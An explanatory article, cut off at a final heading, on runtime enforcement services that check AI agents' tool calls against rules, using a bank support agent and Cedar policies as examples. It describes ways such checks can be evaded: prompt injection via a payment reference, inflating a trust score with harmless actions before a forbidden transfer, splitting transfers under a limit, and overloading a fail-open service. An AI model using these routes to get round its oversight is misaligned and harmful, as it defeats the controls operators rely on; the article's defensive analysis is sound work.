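# Runtime rule checks for automated actions: how they decide, what they log, and how they compare with other guardrails

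## What is a runtime rule check, and what parts does it need?

A runtime rule check is a software test applied to an action after an automated system proposes it but before it takes effect. A separate component, the enforcement service, compares the action with a set of rules, called the policy. Each rule consists of one condition that a machine can test and the consequence that follows. The service then returns a verdict and records the result. The usual verdicts are allow, deny and require a person's approval; some systems also have warn, which lets the action through and flags it.

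Many of the newest enforcement services govern AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and taking actions towards a goal such as resolving a customer's complaint. For agents, the rule check is one kind of guardrail, meaning any mechanism outside the model's training that limits what a running system may do. Rule checks are decades older than agents, and most of their vocabulary comes from operating systems and computer networks.

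### From the model's choice to its effect

A language model on its own only produces output. Brooker points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running the model changes nothing in the world; payments, altered files and sent messages all come from tools. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, gives the model a list of available tools and reads its output. When the output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the harness arranges for that function to run and returns the result to the model for its next turn. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for using tools that other programs run.

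After a model emits a tool call and before the tool runs, the action exists only as a few labelled fields, which a program can hold and inspect. A test script published by Amazon Web Services (AWS) contains a typical call, with the method `tools/call`, the tool name `RefundTool__process_refund`, and three arguments (an order number, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product"). The expected result is a denial. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an article about the company's own enforcement service, places the control between the model and its tools, on the grounds that the model has no other way to affect the outside world.

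Take a bank's support agent with three tools. `verify_identity` takes an account and reports whether the caller has passed verification for it. `initiate_transfer` takes an account, a destination and an amount, and moves the money. `send_email` takes a recipient and a text. The bank has two rules: a transfer needs a verified identity, and transfers may not total more than $5,000 in 12 hours. (The agent is adapted from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, where the cap is $50,000 and there is no email tool.)

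A customer asks to transfer $1,800. The model emits an `initiate_transfer` call, and the harness sends it to the enforcement service instead of straight to the tool. The service finds no successful verification for that account, so it denies the transfer. The harness returns the denial to the model as the result of its call. The model can then call `verify_identity` and, if the customer passes, propose the transfer again. This time both conditions hold and the tool runs. If the customer asks to transfer another $3,500 that evening, the total would be $5,300, so the service denies the request even though the customer is verified. Each check adds an entry to the decision log with the proposed action, the rules that applied and the verdict.

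Both of the bank's rules are stateful, meaning that the verdict depends on earlier actions as well as the present one. A $1,000 limit on any single transfer would be simpler, because the service could check it from the call alone. Neither rule covers email. Under default deny, the usual arrangement, the service refuses every action that no rule permits, so the bank has to permit `verify_identity` and `send_email` explicitly. Here it permits both without conditions, even though `send_email` can send account details to any address.

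### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a specification for this sort of component since the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write and run programs on it. The panel concluded that the defence had to sit in whatever part of the system controls the execution of programs. An agent with working credentials for a bank's payment system is in much the same position as that user, and AWS makes the same assumption when it advises treating the model as an untrusted actor.

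The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the system first validates the attempt against a list of authorised types of use. One can picture the list as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device, another program) and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the idea:

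- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, and nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

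Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. Even if the supervisor counts as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several teams had already broken into the system.

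The requirements apply to the bank with little change. "Always invoked" means that every route to the payment system crosses the check. Coverage is the share of a system's possible routes to action that cross the check, and it can easily be less than 100%. "Tamper-proof" means that the agent cannot edit the rules or the history of verifications and transfers that the rules depend on. The third requirement most clearly favours a separate service, because engineers can analyse a short list of rules and the small program that evaluates them, but nobody can analyse a large language model in the same way.

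Anderson also stated that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users. In the bank's case, `verify_identity` is responsible for identifying them. If an impostor passes verification, the enforcement service will release the money even though it has applied its rules correctly.

### Enforcement point, decision point, policy and log

In the 1972 design, one mechanism both makes the decision and enforces it. Network engineers later separated these steps. IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1999), a draft from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, distinguishes a policy decision point, which makes the decision, from a policy enforcement point, which carries it out. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), a general standard for access control, uses the same two parts and adds two more. An administration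 point creates the policies, and an information point supplies attributes, which are facts about the user, the resource or the surroundings that a rule may need.

For the bank, the enforcement point could be a gateway, which is a proxy between the agent and its tools. It receives every tool call and holds it until a verdict arrives. The decision point is the program that evaluates the two rules. The policy is kept in a store that the compliance team can edit but the agent cannot. The information point is whatever system records who has passed verification and how much money has moved since the morning.

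The separation is useful once there is more than one tool. Enforcement points are needed wherever actions pass, but a single decision point can serve all of them, so the bank changes its cap only once. The bank could instead write the limit into the transfer tool's code. That would still be a runtime check, with its parts combined, and it might well be enough for a bank with one tool. AWS acknowledges that such hard-coded checks are more robust than instructions to the model, but says they become difficult to audit and manage when the security logic is spread across many tools and services.

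When the decision point and the enforcement point are separate, the enforcement point may request a decision and get no usable answer, a failure that a combined check does not have. XACML provides for some of these cases. Besides permit and deny, its decision point can return "Indeterminate" when it could not complete the evaluation, or "NotApplicable" when no policy covers the request.

The log's place in this scheme is less settled. The XACML glossary has no entry for a log. Its closest term is "obligation", an operation that a policy attaches to its decision and that the enforcement point should perform when it enforces that decision. Writing a log entry could be one such operation. Products for agents tend to include a log from the start. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists detailed logs of policy decisions as a separate feature, for compliance and troubleshooting. Whether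 such a log can be trusted later depends on what it records and who can change it.

### Two precedents

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, has a built-in check of this kind. People and programs change the cluster by sending requests to its API server. After the server confirms who sent a request and that they are allowed to make it, pieces of code called admission controllers intercept the request before the server stores the change. Mutating controllers, which can edit the request, run first, followed by validating controllers, which can only accept or reject it. If any controller in either phase rejects the request, the whole request fails. For example, one controller rejects any request to delete one of three areas reserved for the system.

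Another of them, ImagePolicyWebhook, separates enforcement from decision, as XACML does. The API server sends a remote service a short description of the containers (packaged programs) that someone wants to run. The service replies whether they are allowed and, if not, why. The API server then acts on the reply.

A large limit of admission control is that it does not apply to requests that only read data, so it cannot stop someone from seeing data they should not see. The authorisation step before it has to do that. In Anderson's terms, the system always invokes the check for changes and never for reads, which is a good design as long as people don't rely on admission control to cover every request.

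The other precedent is a legal duty. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that lend their access to customers. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to reject certain orders before they enter the market, including orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set aggregate credit or capital threshold, orders outside set limits of price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The aggregate threshold is the same sort of rule as the bank's $5,000 cap, because an order that is harmless by itself can still push the total over the limit.

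The SEC's rule also covers who controls the mechanism and who is responsible for it, which Anderson's three requirements hardly address. The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker cannot control the settings that limit his own orders. A broker may hand some of the regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, but the broker remains responsible for them. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify the result. A bank that gives an agent access to its payment system faces the same questions, starting with who may raise the cap.

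### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a check

The easiest way to impose a rule on an agent is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation begins. Researchers who build test environments for agents often do this. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents with emotional users, gives its bank agent a page of written policy. The agent must authenticate the user at the start by looking up their client number from their email address, help only one user per conversation, and start transfers only to verified beneficiaries. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a study of policy compliance, casts the model as an analyst at a retail bank and tells it that the bank's policy manual governs the case and that its actions will be recorded for later review.

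The model receives such an instruction as input, along with the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls. The instruction influences which call the model proposes, but it cannot stop or change the call once the model has proposed it.

The model may misread the business rule, a risk AWS warns about. For example, if a customer gives his date of birth in the chat, the model might treat this as verification and never call `verify_identity`. The model may also disregard the rule, sometimes because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to redirect its behaviour. The text could be a payment reference claiming that a branch has already confirmed the customer's identity. AWS says this works because language models receive commands and data in the same form and don't reliably tell them apart. In either case, the harness receives a well-formed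 transfer request and, without a check, carries it out.

The prompt is still useful, because an agent that knows the verification rule will usually verify first and avoid a refused call. Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, grants that careful prompting does a lot for an agent's success rate and cost, but holds that it is insufficient for safety. He and his employer have an enforcement product to promote, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat, but the central argument does not depend on how often models go wrong. If every transfer goes through the check and the recorded history is accurate, the bank knows that the agent can move at most $5,000 in 12 hours, whatever the model has read or misunderstood. With the rule only in the prompt, the bank has an estimate of how often the model complies, and that estimate may not hold when someone is trying to make the model break the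 rule.

### The main alternatives

Three other guardrails can be used at or near the same point. A classifier is a trained model that scores an input, output or action as acceptable or not. A model judge is a similar guardrail that uses a language model prompted to make that decision. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Human approval holds an action until a person agrees to it. This works for occasional critical steps, but AWS notes that it can wear reviewers down when it becomes the main control.

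Guardrails that block actions can be compared by their recall, which is the share of harmful cases they block, and their false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases they block. A rule that works exactly as written can still have a high false-positive rate. For example, the $5,000 cap will stop a verified customer from paying a $6,000 deposit on a flat.

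## How does an enforcement service reach a verdict on a proposed action?

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its Policy feature checks their tool calls. A single check is easy to follow in this system because AWS documents most of the steps and its rule language, Cedar, is open source with exactly defined behaviour. AWS made the feature generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

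### One check from start to finish

In this version of the $1,800 transfer example, the customer has signed in to the bank's website. When the gateway intercepts the `initiate_transfer` call, it has both the call itself and an identity token, as AWS's *Policy Overview* describes. The token is a signed record from the login system that lists facts about the user, such as a username and a role.

The gateway puts both into a standard form with four fields:

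- The principal is whoever makes the request. Here it is the user that the token identifies, and the other facts in the token go with it as tags.
- The action is the tool named in the call.
- The resource is normally the thing that the action affects. In AgentCore it is always the gateway, so the customer's bank account appears among the arguments instead.
- The context contains the arguments: the account, the destination and the amount.

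The tags are more trustworthy than the arguments. The model writes the arguments, so a prompt injection can change them, but as AWS points out, the model cannot alter what is in the token. If the bank wrote a rule that relied on an argument called `customer_verified`, the rule would be worthless, because the model could fill in "true". In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the enforcement service takes a fresh snapshot of the business's database at every check and works out the relevant facts from that, so a claim in the call that the customer has already agreed has no effect.

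The policy engine, AgentCore's decision point, then finds the rules that apply to the request, evaluates their conditions and combines the results into one verdict. The gateway acts on the verdict and logs it. Cedar has no "require approval" verdict, so a bank that wants a person to approve large transfers has to arrange that separately.

Other services add or reorder steps. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. The gateway first verifies a signature on the user's message, then checks the tool call against roles, argument limits and rate limits, and finally writes an audit entry. The rate limits count only allowed calls, so an attacker can't use up a customer's quota with calls that the gateway rejects.

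It also matters when the service records a call. Sankar and colleagues' service records an allowed call before the tool runs. If the bank's transfer tool then times out, the money may or may not have moved. A service that records calls only after the tool responds would have no record of the first attempt, so it could allow a second one and the money could be sent twice.

### Three rules for the bank

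AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* divides a rule into an effect, a scope and optional conditions. The effect is `permit` or `forbid`. The scope is the set of principals, actions and resources the rule covers. The conditions, in `when` and `unless` clauses, can test the tags and the arguments.

Plain Cedar has no memory of earlier tool calls, so it cannot look up whether `verify_identity` succeeded. Assume that the bank's login system issues a new token after a successful verification, with the account number in a tag called `verified_account`. The bank could then write these rules (with the gateway's long identifier shortened):

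```
// Basic tools
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action in [AgentCore::Action::"Bank__verify_identity",
             AgentCore::Action::"Bank__send_email"],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
);

// Verified transfers
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank__initiate_transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
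)
when {
  principal.hasTag("verified_account") &&
  principal.getTag("verified_account") == context.input.account
};

// Size limit
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank__initiate_transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 5000 };
```

The last comparison works for amounts in whole dollars. For amounts with cents, the bank would need a separate decimal type, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*.

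For each request, every rule comes out as true or false (or as an error, which is a more awkward case). Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining them. If any forbid rule is true, the verdict is deny. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true, the verdict is allow. If no rule is true, the verdict is deny. Here is how three transfers turn out:

| Transfer | Basic tools (permit) | Verified transfers (permit) | Size limit (forbid) | Verdict |
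|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800, customer verified for the account | false | true | false | allow |
| $1,800, customer not verified | false | false | false | deny |
| $6,000, customer verified for the account | false | true | true | deny |

Cedar also returns the rules that determined the verdict. For the $6,000 transfer, it returns the size limit. For the unverified customer, it returns an empty list, because no rule forbade the transfer and none permitted it. The first kind of denial is much easier to explain from the log.

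The size limit applies to each transfer separately, so it is weaker than the bank's real 12-hour cap. To add up earlier transfers, the bank would need Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on what has already happened in a session.

### Why the order of the rules doesn't matter

Cedar's verdict depends only on whether any permit rule is true and whether any forbid rule is true, so the order in which the engine evaluates the rules doesn't matter. In some other systems, the verdict depends on which rules have priority. In aiAuthZ, for example, a policy attached to a user takes precedence over the policy of the user's workspace, so a reader has to know both to predict the result.

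Under Cedar's approach, a compliance officer who reads the size limit knows that no permit rule, including one added later, can allow a $6,000 transfer. But exceptions are awkward. If the bank wants to let private-banking customers send more than $5,000, adding a permit rule won't work, because the forbid rule would override it. The bank has to add an `unless` clause to the forbid rule. That clause only exempts those customers from the forbid rule, so a permit rule must still cover the transfer.

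An overly broad forbid rule can also make a permit rule useless without anyone noticing. AWS gives the example of a shop that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers but also forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so no gold customer can get a refund. Each rule looks reasonable alone, so AWS automatically analyzes the whole set for such conflicts when someone attaches the rules to a gateway.

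### Rules that produce an error

A condition can also fail to evaluate, for example because it compares text with a number or reads a tag that the token does not contain. Cedar then ignores the rule when it reaches its verdict.

Skipping a permit rule that produces an error is harmless, since the request loses one possible reason for approval and default deny still applies. Skipping a forbid rule can be dangerous. For example, the bank's fraud team might forbid transfers when the tag `fraud_flag` equals "yes", but the login system might not put that tag in every token. If a token lacks the tag, the rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, and a verified transfer goes through.

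When a rule causes an error, Cedar skips that rule and reports the error along with the verdict. Skipping is the only behaviour built into the engine, according to the source code of version 4.11.0, but an application that calls Cedar directly can still choose to refuse the request when it sees an error. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules might suddenly refuse everything when someone adds a faulty 101st.

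Sankar and colleagues made the opposite choice, so their service allows an action only if every relevant rule evaluates without error. That seems the better default for a bank, because someone will probably notice within minutes if a faulty rule blocks all transfers, but may not notice one that blocks none until money is missing.

Cedar's main protection is catching faulty rules before they run. A schema lists the valid names and types, and a validator checks each rule against it. Cedar's validation documentation gives the example of a rule written for `Uzer` instead of `User`, which is well-formed but would never match anything. AgentCore generates the schema from tool descriptions and rejects rules that don't fit it. AWS says this rules out whole classes of runtime errors, though other errors can still occur.

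### Governance-as-a-Service: verdicts that depend on a record

An agent's past conduct affects Cedar's verdict only if someone supplies it as a fact. *Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) proposes a service that keeps a score for each agent and uses it to decide how severely to respond.

Its rules are entries in a JSON file, a common text format for structured data. Each has an identifier, a description, a pattern, a type and a severity between 0 and 1. The pattern is either a condition or a text search. The rule against hate speech, for example, searches for "racist", "hate" or "discriminate" and has a severity of 0.9. That pattern would also match "Employers must not discriminate", so the rule's verdicts are predictable but not necessarily right.

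Each rule is one of three types. Coercive rules cover things that must not happen, and a violation blocks the action. Normative rules cover ethical or procedural standards, and a violation produces a warning but the action goes ahead. Mimetic rules encourage good practice, such as giving evidence for claims in an essay.

The enforcement function takes five inputs: the agent, the proposed action, the situation, the active rules and the agent's history of violations. It returns allow, warn, block or escalate. Escalating can mean passing the case to a person. The service first tests which rules the action violates, then chooses a response. In the paper's adaptive mode, it returns warn for a first violation of a non-coercive rule if the agent's score is above a threshold, and escalate for repeated violations or a low score. When an action violates several rules, block takes priority, followed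 by escalate, warn and allow. Below a critical score, the service can block everything the agent does.

The score is the trust factor:

TF = α(1 − Vnorm/N) + β(1 − Vcoer/N) + γ(1 − Vmim/N) − δS

N is the number of actions the agent has taken. Vnorm, Vcoer and Vmim are the numbers of normative, coercive and mimetic violations among them. S is the total severity of the violations, with recent violations counting for more. α, β, γ and δ are weights that the operator chooses for the three kinds of violation and for severity.

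Each of the first three terms is a weight multiplied by the share of actions without that kind of violation. If the first three weights are 1/3, so that a perfect record scores 1, and S is left out, an agent with two coercive violations in 10 actions scores (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or about 0.93. After another 90 actions, all harmless, its score rises to (1 + 0.98 + 1)/3, or about 0.99. The bank's support agent might send a hundred routine emails in a morning, and each one would reduce the effect of its two forbidden transfers on its score.

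The severity term corrects this only for a while. In the paper's definition, each violation's severity shrinks by a constant factor with every later action. Suppose that factor is 0.9, the two violations were the agent's ninth and tenth actions, each had a severity of 0.9, and δ is also 1/3. Immediately afterwards S is 1.71 and the score falls to 0.36, which could well trigger a response. After 10 harmless actions the score is back to 0.77. After 90 it is 0.99 again, because S has almost vanished. (The paper's appendix has a different formula that divides S by N as well, so harmless volume would dilute severity even faster.)

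The more serious problem is the assumption that past compliance predicts future compliance. This is reasonable for an agent that is simply bad at its job, but a prompt injection can redirect an agent with a perfect record in a single step. An attacker who knows about the score can also have the agent behave well until the important transfer.

The harm a misleadingly high score can do depends on what the score is allowed to change. In the paper's main text, a coercive violation leads to a block whatever the score, but a decision table in the appendix gives a highly trusted agent only a warning for the same violation. Under that table, the bank's agent could send enough emails to raise its score, then exceed the transfer limit and receive only a warning. An operator should use such a score only to make enforcement stricter.

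### What the simulations found

Gaurav and colleagues tested the service in essay writing and stock trading, with agents built on the open models Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran three simulations in each setting. The first had no enforcement, the second added the service, and the third added adversarial prompts or trades that deliberately broke the rules.

For the essays, separate agents chose a controversial topic, wrote a draft, revised it and checked the grammar. The service assessed the results against eight rules, such as a ban on invented facts and a requirement to present several perspectives. No essay met the standard in the first simulation, and one (6.7%) did in the second. Average trust scores ranged from 1.63 to 2.28 in the second simulation and from 1.33 to 1.70 in the third. These scores are hard to interpret because, according to the appendix, the score lies between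 0 and 1.

The trading agents used historical share prices and had five rules, including a limit of 5% of the portfolio on any position, a ban on short selling and a ban on buying with less than $500 in cash. In the second simulation, the service blocked 33 of 42 proposed trades, all for exceeding the position limit. In the third, it blocked 693, allowed 7, allowed 5 more with a warning and escalated 5. The average trust score was 0.727 without enforcement, 0.673 with it and 0.639 with the rule-breaking trades. The score was highest without enforcement because violations were not counted and so could not lower it.

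The trading results show that the mechanism can intercept proposals and apply its rules, but they provide little evidence about whether the rules prevent harm. Blocking every trade above 5% guarantees that no such trade goes through. The simulation does not establish how many of the 33 blocked trades would have lost money or what the agents gave up by not making them. In the third simulation, the same researchers designed both the rules and the faults, whereas a real attacker would look for harmful trades that the rules don't mention.

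A further test used 100 inputs for each of three kinds of attack. At first, 40% of prompt injections got past the rules, as did 35% of requests that described a banned action in different words and 50% of outputs that pretended to comply. After the researchers changed the rules, the figures fell to 10%, 15% and 20%. But they used the same inputs before and after, so new attacks might get through more often. The paper also reports a precision of 95% (the share of blocked actions that were harmful) and a recall of 90%, ahead of a keyword filter and OpenAI's moderation service. However, these results come from simulations that the paper's rules were written for.

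### What the agent learns from a denial

When an agent asks for the list of available tools, AgentCore's gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse, so calls to those tools never come up for a verdict. The gateway still lists `initiate_transfer`, because the rules permit some transfers and the arguments aren't known until the agent makes the call.

When AgentCore denies a call, the agent receives an error. The example in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* reads "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", followed by a note that no policy applied and the request was denied by default. If the call was denied because the customer is unverified, the agent has to guess that it should call `verify_identity`, since the message doesn't mention verification.

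Sankar and colleagues tested whether a better explanation of a denial helps the agent. They ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbid, and with the guard they executed none. In one condition, a denied agent learned only that the call had not run. In another, it also received the rule it had violated and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

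With hints, agents retried blocked calls less often and recovered 48 actions after a denial, up from 34. Overall task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with hints. Four of the five models did better with hints than with bare denials, but the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested another enforcement service on the same benchmark. Most trials with a denied call still succeeded (52 of 68 for the airline and 108 of 131 for the shop).

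An agent can therefore often still complete its task another way after a denial. But a detailed explanation can also help an agent that someone has manipulated. "Verify the customer first" reveals little that such an agent could exploit, because it can only comply by doing what the bank wants. "Transfers above $5,000 are forbidden" reveals the limit, so the agent could send $4,900 twice unless another rule limits the total.

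Sankar and colleagues also tried having software correct the call. Of 252 calls denied because of their argument values, a search found a permissible change for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, the search can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40. They tested this on recorded denials, not in live use. The bank would need to use it carefully, since a $5,000 transfer doesn't help a customer who owes a $6,000 deposit.

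### Trying out a rule before enforcing it

A new rule may block far more than its author intended. AgentCore therefore has a log-only mode, which evaluates a rule on real requests and records the result without acting on it. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, an operator can apply the mode to one rule while the others remain in force, or to a whole engine, so that the gateway blocks nothing.

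The most useful number from log-only mode is the count of requests whose verdict the new rule would have changed. Suppose the bank wants to lower its size limit from $5,000 to $2,000. It adds the stricter forbid rule in log-only mode and waits two weeks. If the count is 400, staff can check whether those transfers were suspicious or ordinary payments such as rent. AWS says that if the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. Zero could also mean that the rule contains a mistake and never matches anything, so the bank should send a few test transfers that the rule ought to stop.

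The trial can miss some problems. The engine tests each log-only rule together with the active rules but separately from other log-only rules, so it can miss the combined effect of two new ones. The agent never receives a denial during the trial, so the bank doesn't learn how it will react to one. The trial can also hide errors in the service's own configuration. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that a missing permission can cause silent failures in log-only mode that become apparent only when enforcement begins.

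### How long a check takes

Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. The research paper *Cedar* (2024) reports median times of 4 to 5 microseconds for a set of rules modelled on Google Drive and about 11 microseconds for one modelled on GitHub, with 99% of requests taking less than 20 microseconds. These measurements exclude network communication and assume that the rules and data are already in memory. The Cedar language has no loops, so a rule can't run indefinitely.

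A separate service is slower, though still fast by the standards of an agent. *ARACDE* (2026), which adds access rules to existing databases, measured Cedar running as a separate service. A check took about 0.5 milliseconds with one rule and about 1.6 milliseconds with either ten or 10,000 rules. If the service is in another data centre, network delay adds to these times.

Asking a language model to make the decision takes much longer. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a model to check each proposed change against the written policy and the conversation, which added an average of 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built their own version of that method for comparison. It increased the average running time of a simulation by 74%, while their rule-based check took microseconds. The bank's agent may spend several seconds composing each reply, so a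 customer would not notice the delay from a rule check.

### When no verdict arrives

If the service crashes, loses its connection or takes too long to answer, the enforcement point has to either refuse the action (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

AgentCore fails closed in the cases that AWS documents. If the gateway lacks permission to consult the policy engine, it denies all tool calls, even those that a rule permits. It also denies all calls if a customer encrypts its rules with its own key and the key becomes unavailable, according to AWS's *Encrypt your AgentCore policy engine with a customer-managed KMS key*. An administrator who disables the wrong key can therefore stop every agent at once, and if someone deletes the key, the bank can't recover those rules. AWS recommends setting up emergency access procedures.

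MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a component that sends prompts and responses to AWS's content-moderation service. By default, the component rejects a request if the service fails or doesn't answer within five seconds. Customers can instead choose the "Fail Open" option, which lets the request go ahead unmoderated.

Failing open can make sense when an outage would do more harm than an unchecked action, for example with a tool that only looks up branch opening hours. For transfers, it would let attackers bypass the rules by overloading the service. In the ARACDE tests, the Cedar service answered 99% of requests within 15 milliseconds at a load of 1,000 requests a second, but above 1,400 a second it ran out of connections and 10.5% of requests failed. If the bank's gateway failed open under that load, about one in ten transfers would go through unchecked.

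## What can rules that remember earlier actions prevent?

A call to `initiate_transfer` for $1,800 looks the same whether the agent verified the customer a minute ago or not at all. The Cedar rules above avoid this problem because the bank's login system records the verification in the customer's token. The bank would have to build a similar mechanism for every other past fact a rule needs, such as how much money has already moved.

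Leaks raise the same problem. Suppose the bank gives its agent a fourth tool, `read_statement`, which returns a customer's recent transactions. The agent has good reasons both to read statements and to email people outside the bank, such as a customer's solicitor. But if it reads a statement and then emails an unknown address, it may be sending the statement to a thief. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that most violations organisations care about are of this kind, and that they can involve several agents. In one of their examples, a financial firm has to keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they can breach that separation.

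### Making the verdict depend on the path

Kaptein and colleagues write each rule as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, along with registered facts such as its purpose and risk class. P is the path of steps the agent has completed so far, each with its type, input and output. The proposed step is s. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read deal data. The function returns the probability that s would break the rule. It must be deterministic so that an auditor who enters the same four inputs gets the same result.

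Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of step, and returns 0 or 1. The Cedar rules for the bank also use the call's arguments, but not P. An instruction in the prompt isn't such a function, because it doesn't evaluate anything.

The service can check each call without rereading the whole path. For most rules, it can keep a few values, such as whether a verification has succeeded or how sensitive the most sensitive record was, and update them after each step. For the bank's cap, it has to store each transfer's amount and time, because transfers drop out of the total after 12 hours.

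Most of the paper's example rules return 0 or 1, but its rule against leaks is graded. If the agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale that ends at 5, any later step that sends data outside the organisation scores 0.6. The engine combines the scores of all the rules into the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

It then lets the step pass, pauses the agent or blocks the step, depending on v.

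This scoring is the least convincing part of the proposal. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block a step that no single rule would block. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this, and also concede that current scores measure severity, not probability, because nobody has enough labelled runs to calibrate them. The organisation's overall risk budget is also a problem because it includes only the score of the last step in each task. If an agent emails a statement to an outsider (0.6) and then looks up a branch's opening hours, the last step scores 0 under the leak rule, so the budget omits the leak.

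The paper reports no experiments, though it describes an engine that Kaptein and Khan's company, Kyvvu, is developing. The four inputs are still convenient for comparing real systems, because most systems leave out at least one input.

### What a monitor can prevent by stopping a run

Even a service that remembers the whole path can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before any step that would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead.

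Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make that run acceptable, because the run might end there. Every run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties.

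"Never transfer before verification" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a specific transfer, which a monitor can refuse. Computer scientists call "Every complaint is eventually answered" a liveness property, because any finite record of actions could still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Even if a complaint has waited a year, the agent could answer it tomorrow, so no finite record proves that the agent has broken the rule.

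Schneider's simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor is an automaton, a set of states and the steps between them. It starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The "file read" state has no step for sending a message, so the monitor halts a program that tries to send one. The bank could use the same two states for `read_statement` and `send_email`, storing the current state in one bit of memory.

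That rule is stricter than the one the bank really wants, which is that statements shouldn't leak. Whether an email leaks a balance depends on whether the email would have been different if the balance had been different. Answering that means comparing the actual run with runs that never happened, so it fails the first of Schneider's conditions. A monitor can only enforce a stricter substitute, such as no outside email after reading a statement. The substitute does prevent the leak, by that route at least, but it also blocks the harmless email to the solicitor. (Information-flow labels, which track where data came from, allow narrower substitutes.)

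These rules also cannot ensure that a promise is kept. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide it. The monitor cannot make the seller provide the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, the bank can forbid its agent to take on other work while a complaint is open, but the agent can comply by doing nothing.

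A deadline such as "no complaint waits more than 48 hours" is a safety property, because the agent breaks it at an exact moment. But the monitor can only raise an alarm, not prevent the violation, because time keeps passing even if the monitor halts the agent. If the limit is ten tool calls instead of 48 hours, the monitor can enforce it by refusing the eleventh, though the customer may still be waiting.

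Enforcement services for agents usually refuse a single call and let the agent carry on. Schneider considered similar monitors, which notify the program of a violation, and concluded that giving them the option of either notifying or halting the program doesn't enable them to enforce any additional rules.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

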